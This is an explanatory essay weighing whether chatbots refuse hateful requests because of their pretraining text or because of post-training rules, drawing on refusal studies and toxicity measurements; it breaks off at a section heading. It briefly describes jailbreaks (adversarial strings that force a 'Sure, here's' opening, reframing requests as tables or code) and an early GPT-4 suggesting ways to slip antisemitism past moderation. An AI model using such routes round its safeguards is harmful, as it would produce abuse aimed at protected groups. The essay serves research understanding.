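# Why Chatbots Refuse Racist and Nazi Requests: Training Text and Post-Training Rules

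## What a refusal is, and two explanations of it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text with billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots will write most of what their users ask for, including speeches, poems and advertisements, but they usually decline to write racist abuse or praise of Nazism. One common explanation is that the company behind the chatbot imposed a rule against such material after the main part of the training. Another is that the refusal comes from the human writing in the training data, where an assistant who receives such a request tends to turn it down. Which explanation is correct bears on whether a chatbot would write such material if its developer deleted the rule.

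### From the message to the reply

When a user types "Write a speech praising Hitler", the chatbot's software places the sentence in a transcript that labels each message by its source, and the model receives the whole transcript. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five labels: system, developer (a business that builds on OpenAI's models), user, assistant and tool. A system prompt often precedes the user's message. It contains instructions from the developer or operator, and the user may never see it. The transcript ends where the assistant's message should begin.

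The software cuts this transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the transcript and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a token that marks the end of the message. If *x* is the transcript and *y₁, y₂, …, yₙ* are the tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is

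P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model generates "I can't help with that" through this loop, just as it would generate the opening line of a speech. Some models first generate hidden reasoning that may address the merits of the request, but the same loop produces those tokens too.

The first few tokens of a reply strongly affect whether the rest of it refuses or complies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that most refusals in a sample of 256 examples from a safety-training dataset open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. A reply that starts with "I'm sorry, but" is unlikely to continue with a speech praising Hitler. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses an attack in which researchers searched for strings of odd characters that make a reply open with words like "Sure, here's". After that opening, the model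 will probably comply.

These probabilities come from two stages of training. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. A base model continues whatever document it receives, so it can act as a crude chatbot if the document is a dialogue that breaks off after the word "Assistant". Askell and others did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, as Marks and colleagues recount. To continue such a dialogue well, the model has to represent what kind of speaker, or persona, the assistant is. A helpful assistant is one of many personas in the training text, alongside novelists, schoolteachers and extremist forum posters.

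Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. Developers train the model on example answers, have people or other AI models choose between replies, and apply reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The result is a chat model, the kind the public uses. Post-training can make the reply about Hitler more likely to start with "I can't", but it does not add a line of code that forbids the speech. A written rule takes effect through the examples and scores that developers derive from it, or through the system prompt.

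A refusal also differs from a block. Companies can run separate programs beside the model that check messages and stop some of them. The user then sees a fixed notice, and the model may never have processed the request. OpenAI's Model Spec mentions such blocking and monitoring but places them outside its scope, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats that the Spec describes the model, not the rest of the product. Neither explanation of refusal covers blocks. Researchers who download a model and run it by itself know that any refusal comes from the model, but those who test a commercial chatbot through its website cannot always tell a refusal from a block.

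### Refusals and their neighbours

Strictly, a refusal is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, but real replies can be harder to classify. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent ChatGPT a mixture of offensive and harmless prompts, labelled the replies by hand, and abandoned a clean division between compliance and refusal. They counted 646 of the 1,706 replies as refusals, but only 346 of these rejected the request outright. Another 215 answered a related but more acceptable question, 61 contradicted an assumption in the prompt, 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway, and 3 urged the user to consider ethics or safety. Nearly half of the refusals in this early study therefore count as refusals only under a broad definition.

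A model asked for the Hitler speech might give a reply that resembles a refusal but isn't one. It might claim inability ("I don't know how to write speeches"), condemn Hitler without addressing the request, or argue that he doesn't deserve praise. It might also evade the request, for instance by writing a few bland paragraphs on German history. Test designers classify these replies in several ways. One widely used set of 939 risky prompts comes with six types of reply. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) lists them: the model can say that it cannot assist, refute the opinion in the prompt, give two perspectives, answer with a disclaimer, say that it lacks the knowledge, or follow the instruction. Of the 939 prompts, 176 concern discrimination, hatred or offensive language. That proportion is typical of the field, where most experiments mix hateful requests with requests about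 weapons, fraud or self-harm.

Of these similar replies, claimed inability most complicates the question of where refusals come from. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into 16 kinds, based on the distinction between what a model cannot do and what it should not do. The labelling scheme in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) also separates explicit refusal from claimed inability, uncertainty and a rejected premise. Many experiments, however, detect refusals by searching for openings like "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This method counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal, even though the model has not declined anything on moral grounds. The post *base llms refuse too* calls such replies incompetent refusals and finds them often in an older base model. A model may also say that it cannot read the user's language, so *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and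 Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gives such replies a separate label in its audit of responses to harmful requests.

The type of reply also does not determine whether it is harmful. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), the paper that introduced the set of 939 prompts, describes harmless replies that followed the instruction and harmful ones that fell under one of the non-compliant types. Answers with disclaimers are classified inconsistently. Reuter and Schulze counted a disavowed answer as a refusal, whereas OpenAI treats a recruiting pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS as a violation even when the model first states that it does not endorse the group's views. OpenAI's convention is better for a speech in praise of Hitler, because the user still gets the speech. "Evasion" has no fixed meaning in this literature either. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, classifies a bare "I cannot answer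 the question" as evasive, though most other schemes would call it a plain refusal.

### Which requests ask for hatred

A message can name Hitler without asking for hateful content. A user may want to know why his speeches moved crowds, or need one translated into English. Another may ask whether a forum post is antisemitic, or want their own angry post rewritten without the slurs. Philosophers of language distinguish using an expression from mentioning it, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies the distinction to online abuse. For example, a moderator who reports deleting a comment that called a group dumb mentions the insult without making it. Automatic toxicity classifiers often flag such sentences anyway.

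OpenAI draws a similar line in the 2025 Model Spec, through two rules that no developer or user can override. One prohibits hateful content about protected groups, including slurs and demeaning language. The other prohibits content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence, which would cover the Hitler speech. Both allow factual and critical discussion. In one worked example, the model quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. The same quotation without that critical context counts as a violation. Under a further rule, the model should translate, paraphrase, summarise or classify sensitive text that the user has pasted in, provided it adds no new sensitive material. A model should therefore translate a Nazi leaflet but not write its missing second page. It may paraphrase a user's angry post without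 the slurs, but a courteous essay in favour of interning a religious minority would still be new hateful content.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a revised version of the document, which its announcement describes as organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with its predecessor and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

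### The two accounts as claims that could be false

Let q(D, R) be the probability that a model refuses a clear request for hateful content. D is the model's pretraining text, and R stands for the rules about such requests that its developer adds afterwards, through post-training or a system prompt. R = 0 means the developer has added no such rules.

According to the **rules account**, chatbots refuse hateful requests because of rules imposed after pretraining. In its strict form, q(D, 0) is close to zero for any ordinary collection of text, and q rises only when R contains a rule against hatred. Arditi and colleagues (2024) take this view of harmful requests in general in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where they write that base models do not refuse them. *base llms refuse too* attributes to the same group the statement that refusal is "developed exclusively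 during fine-tuning" (training after the main stage), and calls this a common assumption.

The **text account** is the claim that chatbots refuse because human text makes refusal the likely continuation of such a request. In its strict form, q(D, 0) is already high when D is ordinary human writing and the transcript presents the speaker as an assistant, and R adds little. A commenter on *base llms refuse too* argued that a base model predicts how the text continues, and that it is reasonable to guess an assistant given a harmful instruction will say no. Another reader doubted that this continuation was obvious, which is fair because many people on the web are happy to write what the user wants.

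The two claims lead to different expectations in four places.

| | If the rules account is right | If the text account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | In a chat transcript, a base model writes the speech or rambles, and seldom declines on moral grounds. | A base model already declines often, and does so more as an "assistant" than as, say, a "henchman". |
| The pretraining data change and post-training stays the same | The refusal rate hardly moves. | Refusals become rarer if the text shows fewer people turning such requests down, and more common if it shows more. |
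| The rules or the persona change | Refusals follow the rules. They end when the developer drops the rule on hatred, and they survive a change of persona. | Refusals follow the persona. An extremist persona complies under unchanged rules, and a decent assistant still declines without the rule. |
| Refusals in the wrong place | Errors follow the wording and examples of the rules: the model declines harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones and misses cases that the developer did not foresee. | Errors follow the habits of human writers: the model is cautious where people treat a topic as touchy and lax where they rarely object. |

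Base models trained only on human writing would be the cleanest test, but recent base models have also been trained on chatbot output. The web has contained transcripts of chatbots refusing requests since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and some developers add text written by their own earlier models. Several recent base models decline requests, and they may be copying refusals that came from rules a company imposed on an earlier chatbot. Because these refusals are learned in pretraining, they count against the strict rules account, but they are poor evidence about what human writing makes likely. Models from before ChatGPT are better evidence on that question, though they are less capable and produce more of the incompetent refusals described above.

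Researchers who experiment on training data need to be careful about exactly what they change. Racist forum posts often come with replies that condemn them, so deleting a whole thread removes both. The text account makes no firm prediction about the effect of this until someone knows which the model learned more from. It does make a firm prediction when researchers add or remove examples of people declining, and the rules account predicts the opposite.

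System prompts are a poor way to tell the two accounts apart. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) found that a system prompt with instructions on what to decline helped most with unsafe requests and with requests that treat the model as a human being. This result fits the rules account, but it also fits the other one, because a system prompt is text that the model continues from, and a base model would plausibly predict that an assistant with such instructions will follow them. Ai2 also found that models without safety training complied more often with dangerous requests. That fits the rules account better, though a developer who rewards a model for following every instruction has also trained it towards the persona of someone who obeys. A better test would change the persona through training that has nothing to do with hatred. Marks and colleagues argue that each training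 example shifts the model towards the kind of character who would give that answer, so training on narrow misconduct could alter replies about Hitler even if no rule on the subject had changed. The strict rules account gives no reason to expect this.

Misplaced refusals are hard to interpret. In one example from Reuter and Schulze, ChatGPT declined to tell a joke about women but told one about men. They suspected that the company's fine-tuning caused the difference. But public writing also treats the two kinds of joke differently, and since they saw only the replies, they could not tell whether the cause was an uneven rule or a pattern in the training text. An error that no human writer would make, or one that appeared on the day a developer changed its policy, would be better evidence for rules.

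The two accounts exclude each other only in their strict forms. q(D, 0) could be well above zero and still far below q(D, R), in which case post-training would be strengthening a tendency that pretraining had already produced. The contribution of each could also differ between requests. OpenAI's rules direct its models to decline to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, and since human writing is full of people who supply lyrics on request, a refusal there almost certainly comes from the rule. People do regularly refuse to praise Hitler, so the training text could explain much more of a model's refusal to do so. The balance could also change over time. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and raises the possibility that longer post-training will leave models less like the personas of their pretraining text.

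## What human text makes likely

The text account traces refusals to human writing, and it rests on four premises:

1. The pretraining text contains both hatred and people rejecting it.
2. A model learns from that text which kinds of speaker write which.
3. The layout of a chat transcript identifies the next speaker as an assistant.
4. Assistants, as the text portrays them, usually decline such requests.

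Several teams have measured how much hateful content web text contains, but their counts don't include how often someone asks for a racist speech and is refused.

### Hatred and its rejection in web text

Most large pretraining collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in its late-2020 edition, kept 5.8 million pages, and ran three hate-speech detectors over them. A neural classifier trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of the pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and 6.38% had at least three matches with a list of hateful terms. The detectors often flagged different things. The word list picked up racial slurs, the older classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the neural classifier's hits were pornography that mentioned violence against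 particular ethnic groups. A common quality filter, which favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, made little difference. The neural classifier flagged 5.77% of the pages that the filter rated best and 5.66% of those it rated worst.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, rated 4.3% of the documents used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as toxic, and 2.1% of those in an open imitation of the same collection. They used Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. That covers much more than racism, and the tool also scores harmless sentences too high when they mention a minority. But some of the material was plainly racist. GPT-2's training text included at least 4,000 documents that people had shared on r/WhiteRights, a forum that Reddit has banned.

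Detectors of this kind tend to overstate the amount of hatred, because they often flag pages that only report it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate pages that promote hatred from pages that report it. They had an OpenAI model label 3 million pages from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two filtered collections that developers use for pretraining. Pages that promoted hatred or violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of each filtered collection. Pages that reported, discussed or argued against it were roughly six to twelve times as common, at 1.2% of Common Crawl, 2.8% of C4 and 3.5% of FineWeb. But the labels for this category are unreliable. When tested on pages that experts had labelled by hand, the method caught only 61% of those promoting hatred or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. Mendu and colleagues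 attribute the errors to pages that repeat a hateful statement to report it.

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues wrote short statements of racist and jingoist rhetoric, used a language model to find documents that such a statement would plausibly follow, and asked eleven coworkers to read and label samples. The readers judged 9.43% of the flagged documents harmful and 5.86% either neutral exposition or counterspeech (text that argues against hateful views). Among the unflagged documents, the figures were 0.66% and 0.80%. Depending on how large the flagged group was, these rates imply that each kind made up between about 1% and 1.5% of the whole corpus. That is a much more even balance than Mendu and colleagues found, perhaps because "harmful" here included propaganda and misinformation.

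Social media contains less hatred than its reputation suggests. *HateDay* (2024) analyses a sample of posts representing one day on Twitter and reports that hate speech was a very small proportion of all content, and that language that was offensive but not hateful was far more common.

Estimates of how much web text is hateful therefore range from 0.2% to over 6%, mostly because the studies use different definitions and detectors. The two studies that also counted text opposing hatred found it roughly as common as hateful text or several times more common. This partly supports the first premise. A model can learn from an encyclopedia entry on lynching that people condemn lynching, but the entry doesn't show anyone refusing a request for a racist speech.

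A model predicts the next words from the words before them, so such a percentage is not the chance that it will write something racist. Even if only 1% of its training text is French, the model will nearly always continue a French letter in French. Similarly, if 0.2% of a billion web pages promote hatred or violence, that is still two million pages, which is plenty for learning how an extremist writes. The model can use what it has learned whenever the context looks like an extremist's page, but in other contexts those pages may hardly matter.

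### Learning who says what

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay constant across one speaker's documents. Someone can write stiffly at work and casually to friends with the same persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what they will write. Pretraining rewards good prediction, so it also rewards working out who is speaking. A head teacher's letter and a forum post about the same racist incident may start with the same ten words, and a model that can tell the two writers apart will predict the rest better.

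There is some evidence that base models learn the range of human speakers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with the chat models made from them, using conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and task-oriented dialogues. It measured the probability each model gave to real human replies and to its own replies. For base models the two were nearly equal, as expected if the models had learned what people tend to write. The chat models gave their own replies much higher probability than human ones. The study did not look at hatred in particular.

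A model can also learn what people approve of. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in missing words, mainly from books and Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and converted each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the line along which the vectors varied most. This line ran from things people condemn to things people approve of, so the position of any new phrase along it gave a moral score between −1 and 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" 0.4.

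To check these scores, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 online workers 117 yes-or-no moral questions. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online workers' answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method also picked the more acceptable of two similar statements in 84% of 966 pairs, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person.

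The result depends partly on the researchers' choices. They selected verbs that earlier work had already rated as positive or negative, and with random verbs the correlation was moderate at best. They also took their vectors from SBERT, a version of BERT with further training on the meaning of sentences, so pretraining alone did not produce them. Some of the model's scores were odd, such as −0.6 for "eating meat", which the online workers rated 0.8. Even so, the vectors contained a fair approximation of common moral opinion, although nobody had trained the model on moral ratings.

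A language model can contain moral information without acting on it. BERT does not hold conversations, so it never refuses anything. To make GPT-2 write less abuse, Schramowski and colleagues had to attach BERT's moral score as an outside filter. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of toxic prompts without the filter, and for 29% with the filter at its strictest setting.

### A sum over speakers

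Kang and colleagues write the distribution of human replies as a mixture over possible speakers, and the same idea gives the probability of a refusal. If *c* is the context and *z* is a possible speaker, then

p(refuse | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(refuse | c, z), summed over all speakers z

The factor p(z | c) is the speaker's weight, the probability that this speaker comes next given the text so far. The other factor is the probability that this speaker would refuse. The formula applies even if a model doesn't store a list of speakers. It describes the replies of an ideal base model that has fully learned the distribution of a representative body of human writing, which real models only approximate.

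Suppose there are just three possible speakers, and someone asks for a speech praising Hitler. Every number below is invented.

| Speaker | Chance that this speaker refuses | Weight in a chat transcript | Weight in an extremist forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Extremist poster | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Novelist | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Total probability of refusal** | | **0.65** | **0.08** |

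In the chat transcript, the probability of refusal is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.652. In the forum thread, the same model refuses the same request only 8% of the time. The novelist usually complies because a novel may need a Nazi character who gives speeches.

The weights come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each speaker's share of the corpus by the chance that this speaker's text would contain the context. Suppose assistants account for 0.1% of the corpus, extremists for 1% and novelists for 10%. Suppose also that, in equal amounts of text from each, a chat transcript with such a request appears 350 times for assistants, 5 times for extremists and once for novelists. The products are 35, 5 and 10, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. If the amount of extremist text doubles and nothing else changes, the products become 35, 10 and 10, and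 the probability of refusal falls from 65% to 59%. In this example, that change is much smaller than the difference in refusal probability between a chat and a forum.

The chat layout makes an assistant the most likely next speaker. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that even without this layout, pretrained models do not spread probability evenly over the characters they can produce. The probabilities also shift as the reply grows. Once a reply has begun with "Sure, here's", its speaker is no longer likely to be one who would refuse. In chat models, however, Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context.

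The 0.90 is the weakest number in the table. If assistants in the training text refused only 40% of such requests, the total for the chat transcript would drop to 30%, and it could not exceed 40% even if the model were certain that the speaker was an assistant. Before chatbots were common, the assistants in human writing were mostly secretaries, shop staff, research assistants and the computers of science fiction, and few of them were asked for a Nazi speech. A model would have to extrapolate from how they handle improper requests in general. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a related worry, that the assistant persona is pieced together from fragments of many speakers and has whatever values those fragments contain. Only tests on base models can show whether the extrapolation ends in a refusal.

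### Base models continue abuse

In the best-known test of this kind, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each one in half. Five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each wrote 25 short continuations of every opening. The models produced at least one toxic continuation for 82% to 90% of the toxic openings and 44% to 60% of the non-toxic ones.

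Because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count, a model could reach 50% on this measure with only about 3% of its continuations being toxic. The difference between the two kinds of opening is more informative, and so is the behaviour of CTRL, a model that accepts a tag for the kind of text it should write. With the Wikipedia tag and no opening sentence, CTRL wrote much less toxic text than the other models, but with the same tag and a toxic opening, it wrote toxic text for 82% of the prompts, nearly as many as the other models did.

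Newer base models behave similarly. Mendu and colleagues gave 10,376 openings from web pages to six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, and had each model continue each opening once. For hate and violence, the text was toxic about 1% of the time after safe openings and 65% of the time after toxic ones. It was toxic 7% of the time after openings in a middle category, which included those that merely discussed the subject. The 65% figure probably overstates what the models added, because the label applied to the opening and continuation together, so a hateful opening could make the whole passage count as hateful regardless of what the model wrote.

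Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran a similar test that also included chat models. After toxic openings, the toxicity figure was 98.75% for the base model Llama 3.1 8B and 62.79% for its chat version. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 99.50% and 79.26%. The paper describes these percentages as average toxicity scores, but they cannot be, because they are higher than the average maximum scores it gives for the same models. They are more likely the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Post-training reduced the abuse, but the chat models still produced a lot of it. They seldom declined, perhaps because a half-finished insult contains no request. In one example, the continuation completed an insult with more profanity, followed by a refusal to engage with that kind of language.

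These results are about toxic text, not requests for it. They still rule out a crude version of the text account, in which a model averages human opinion and is decent because most people are. They fit well with the view that a model's prediction is a sum over possible speakers. The person most likely to finish a racist sentence is the one who started it, so a base model that continues the sentence with more racism is predicting correctly.

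### Base models also refuse

*base llms refuse too*, a post from September 2024, reports a more direct test. The researchers tested three base models and a chat model made from each: Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B with their chat versions, and LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, formatted as a conversation that stopped where the assistant's reply should begin. Each model always produced the most probable next token, so it gave one fixed answer per request. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

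On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The base models were therefore about sixteen times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one. The two rates would be nearly equal if the base models produced "I'm sorry" at random, or whenever they lost track of the conversation.

This method counts pleas of ignorance as refusals. It also misses refusals in unusual wording, which are more likely in a base model, and the researchers expected to have missed some. The other 52% of replies were not all harmful answers, because a base model may repeat the instruction or write nonsense. The post therefore shows that base models often refuse, but not how often they would help.

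For harmful requests in general, these results fit poorly with the strict rules account, under which the refusal rate should be near zero when a developer has added no rules. They fit the strict text account no better, because post-training nearly doubled the rate, from 48% to 90%.

Small changes to the transcript can greatly change how often the base models refuse. Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when the researchers used its official chat layout, so they labelled the speaker "assistant" instead of "model" and added colons. They also removed Vicuna's usual introductory text, since it might have prompted LLaMA 1 to refuse. According to a comment under the post, Pythia 12B, an open base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the transcript had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when Vicuna's introduction was added. That introduction describes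 a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it does not mention refusing.

The sum over speakers would explain the jump from 13% to 100% if the introduction moved most of the weight to a polite assistant. But many of Pythia's refusals were statements that it couldn't do the task, and the comment gives no figure for harmless requests under the same introduction, so Pythia might have refused those too. The researchers also warn against taking the exact rates for base models too seriously.

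### Where those refusals came from

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 learned from text that developers collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their refusals often sounded like a chatbot's, so the models may have learned them from ChatGPT's output. LLaMA 1 serves as a control because all of its web text dates from before November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than a tenth of its training data and are unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests.

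LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. When the researchers adjusted LLaMA 1's internal activity to make it refuse more, its refusals often cited ignorance or inability. Human writing is an obvious source of such replies, since people on forums and help pages often say they can't help because they don't know how. If many of LLaMA 1's refusals are of this kind, the figure of about half overstates how often it declined on moral grounds. LLaMA 1 also sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its refusals may differ from those of newer models because it is a weaker model, not only because its data is older.

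There is similar evidence from two other older models. According to correspondence with another research group mentioned in the post, the base version of Llama 2 7B, trained on data up to September 2022, also refuses. Pythia refuses too, and it was trained on the Pile, a publicly searchable collection that predates ChatGPT. One commenter searched the Pile and found no examples of the refusals Pythia was producing. If that search was thorough, Pythia must have put its refusals together from more general patterns of how people turn requests down, rather than copying them from particular documents. This would support the text account, which depends on models extrapolating in this way, but a single informal search is weak evidence.

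A developer's preferences can also get into pretraining without chatbot transcripts. Another commenter pointed out that the company behind Qwen used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text for Qwen2 and mixed in examples of instructions with answers. Qwen 1.5, the model in the test, may have been trained similarly. Google filtered the pretraining text of Gemma 2 to reduce unsafe material. Developers can also write refusals into the data on purpose, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Pretraining* by turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines.

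Filtering the training text can make refusals more likely without adding any. Suppose a corpus contains 100 exchanges in which someone asks for something harmful, and 60 end in compliance and 40 in refusal. If a filter deletes 45 of the 60 that end in compliance, refusals rise from 40% of the exchanges to 73%. Such refusals fit neither explanation neatly, because the text made them likely, but the developer had edited the text to suit a policy. The commenter who raised the point about Gemma 2 at first thought that filtering was the main explanation, but withdrew the comment after considering LLaMA 1.

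ChatGPT transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, because models that weren't trained on them also refuse. They may well explain why newer base models refuse so fluently and in such familiar words. The older models' refusal rates differ widely, at 13% for Pythia and about half for LLaMA 1, and include an unknown number of incompetent refusals.

It is also unclear how far any of this applies to hateful requests. JailbreakBench divides its 100 requests equally among ten kinds of harm, and harassment and discrimination together make up one of them. Even a separate count of refusals for those ten requests would be too small to settle the question. If a model refused five, its true refusal rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 19% and 81%. Newer tests that focus on hatred, such as the one by Mendu and colleagues, use half-finished text and contain no requests. A base model might refuse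 the Hitler speech more often than the average harmful request, since condemnation of Nazism is so common in books and news. It might also refuse less often, because almost anyone can write a speech, so there would be fewer refusals like the "I don't know how" that someone could truthfully give to a question about building a bomb.

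## How written rules become trained behaviour

According to the rules account, a chatbot declines to write a speech praising Hitler because its developer wrote a rule against such requests and post-training taught the model to follow it. The account also claims that the model would seldom have declined after pretraining alone, and that it would write the speech if the developer had left the rule out. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models already declined many harmful requests, which counts against the claim about pretraining. The other claims could still be true, because a rule can make a model refuse reliably when it previously refused only sometimes.

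Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, gave an early statement of this view in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, published on BLOG@CACM in February 2023. He compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's Tay (2016) and Meta's Galactica (November 2022), two earlier chatty systems that their makers withdrew within days. Galactica would write about the supposed benefits of antisemitism with almost no effort from the user, while ChatGPT, released about two weeks later, often rebuffed simple requests for antisemitism. Marcus attributed the difference to guardrails created by reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought these guardrails were superficial because they relied on similarity of wording and involved no understanding of right and wrong.

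However, the two systems differed in more than their guardrails. Meta had trained Galactica mainly on scientific papers and reference works, and users often had it write an encyclopedia-style article on a topic they entered. An encyclopedia article has no speaker who could refuse, so the text account also predicts that Galactica would write the article and that a chatbot would refuse more often.

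A news report from ChatGPT's first weeks gives better evidence that the company's choices mattered. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's Impressive New Chatbot Isn't Immune to Racism* (2022) reports that ChatGPT answered a request for a racist joke by saying it was "not capable of generating offensive or harmful content". Few people would turn down a joke in those words. But Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, got racist answers by asking for a table or a computer program instead. He argued that a model's output depends on many choices by engineers as well as on its training text.

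### From a sentence to examples and comparisons

To train a model on a rule such as "do not produce hateful content", developers often start with examples. Staff or contractors collect requests that fall under the rule and write the reply the model should give to each. If the request is for a speech praising Hitler, the reply might be a brief apology, a refusal to praise him, and an offer to explain why his speeches moved crowds.

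The model then trains on the pair much as it did in pretraining, except that only the reply counts. If *x* is the request and *y₁, …, yₙ* are the tokens of the reply, the training software computes

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

and adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11, so the adjustment makes the desired reply more probable. The same numbers inside the model serve every request. Refusal therefore also becomes likelier for requests that the model represents in a similar way, such as one for a poem in honour of Goebbels.

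Example replies are slow to write, and they contain no bad replies for contrast. Developers therefore also collect comparisons. A rater sees two or more replies to one request and says which is better, and these choices train a reward model, a second language model that gives each reply a score *r*. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply *a* to reply *b* is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

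If the refusal scores 1.5 and the speech −0.5, the chance that the rater prefers the refusal is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The written rule affects this process only through the instructions that raters receive. Raters told to put helpfulness first might prefer a well-written racist speech to a refusal, and the reward model would then learn to score such speeches higher.

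### Obedience without a rule

OpenAI came close to running this experiment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine replies. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it reversed that order only for the final evaluation.

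The researchers then had both models complete half-finished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, the test by Gehman and colleagues. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without the instruction. When instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3. These results concern toxic text in general and come from models that are now very old, but they show that training for obedience alone can increase abusive output, at least when the user asks for it.

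OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) compares an early version of GPT-4, trained only to follow instructions, with the released version. One prompt asked for ways of writing "I hate Jews" that Twitter would not take down. The early version offered several. The released version also complied, writing a sentence that expressed strong dislike of people who follow Judaism. Overall, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests that broke its content policy.

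Smaller models show a hint of the same effect. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained Gemma 2 9B on ordinary requests and answers without adding any refusals. When the answers came from Dolly, a collection written by people, the model declined 16% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests. When they came from Alpaca, which GPT-4 had written, it declined 32%, perhaps because GPT-4's answers reflected some of its caution. Both figures are below the 48% that *base llms refuse too* reported for three base models, including Gemma 2 9B. The tests and the ways of counting differ, so the drop may not be real, but it is in the direction InstructGPT's results would suggest.

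A rule against hatred may therefore work partly by counteracting another part of post-training, the training for obedience. If a developer deleted the rule but kept that training, the resulting chatbot might refuse less often than its base model. That would fit the rules account's prediction that removing the rule ends refusals, but it would not show that the pretraining text had contributed nothing.

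### Building the rule into the score

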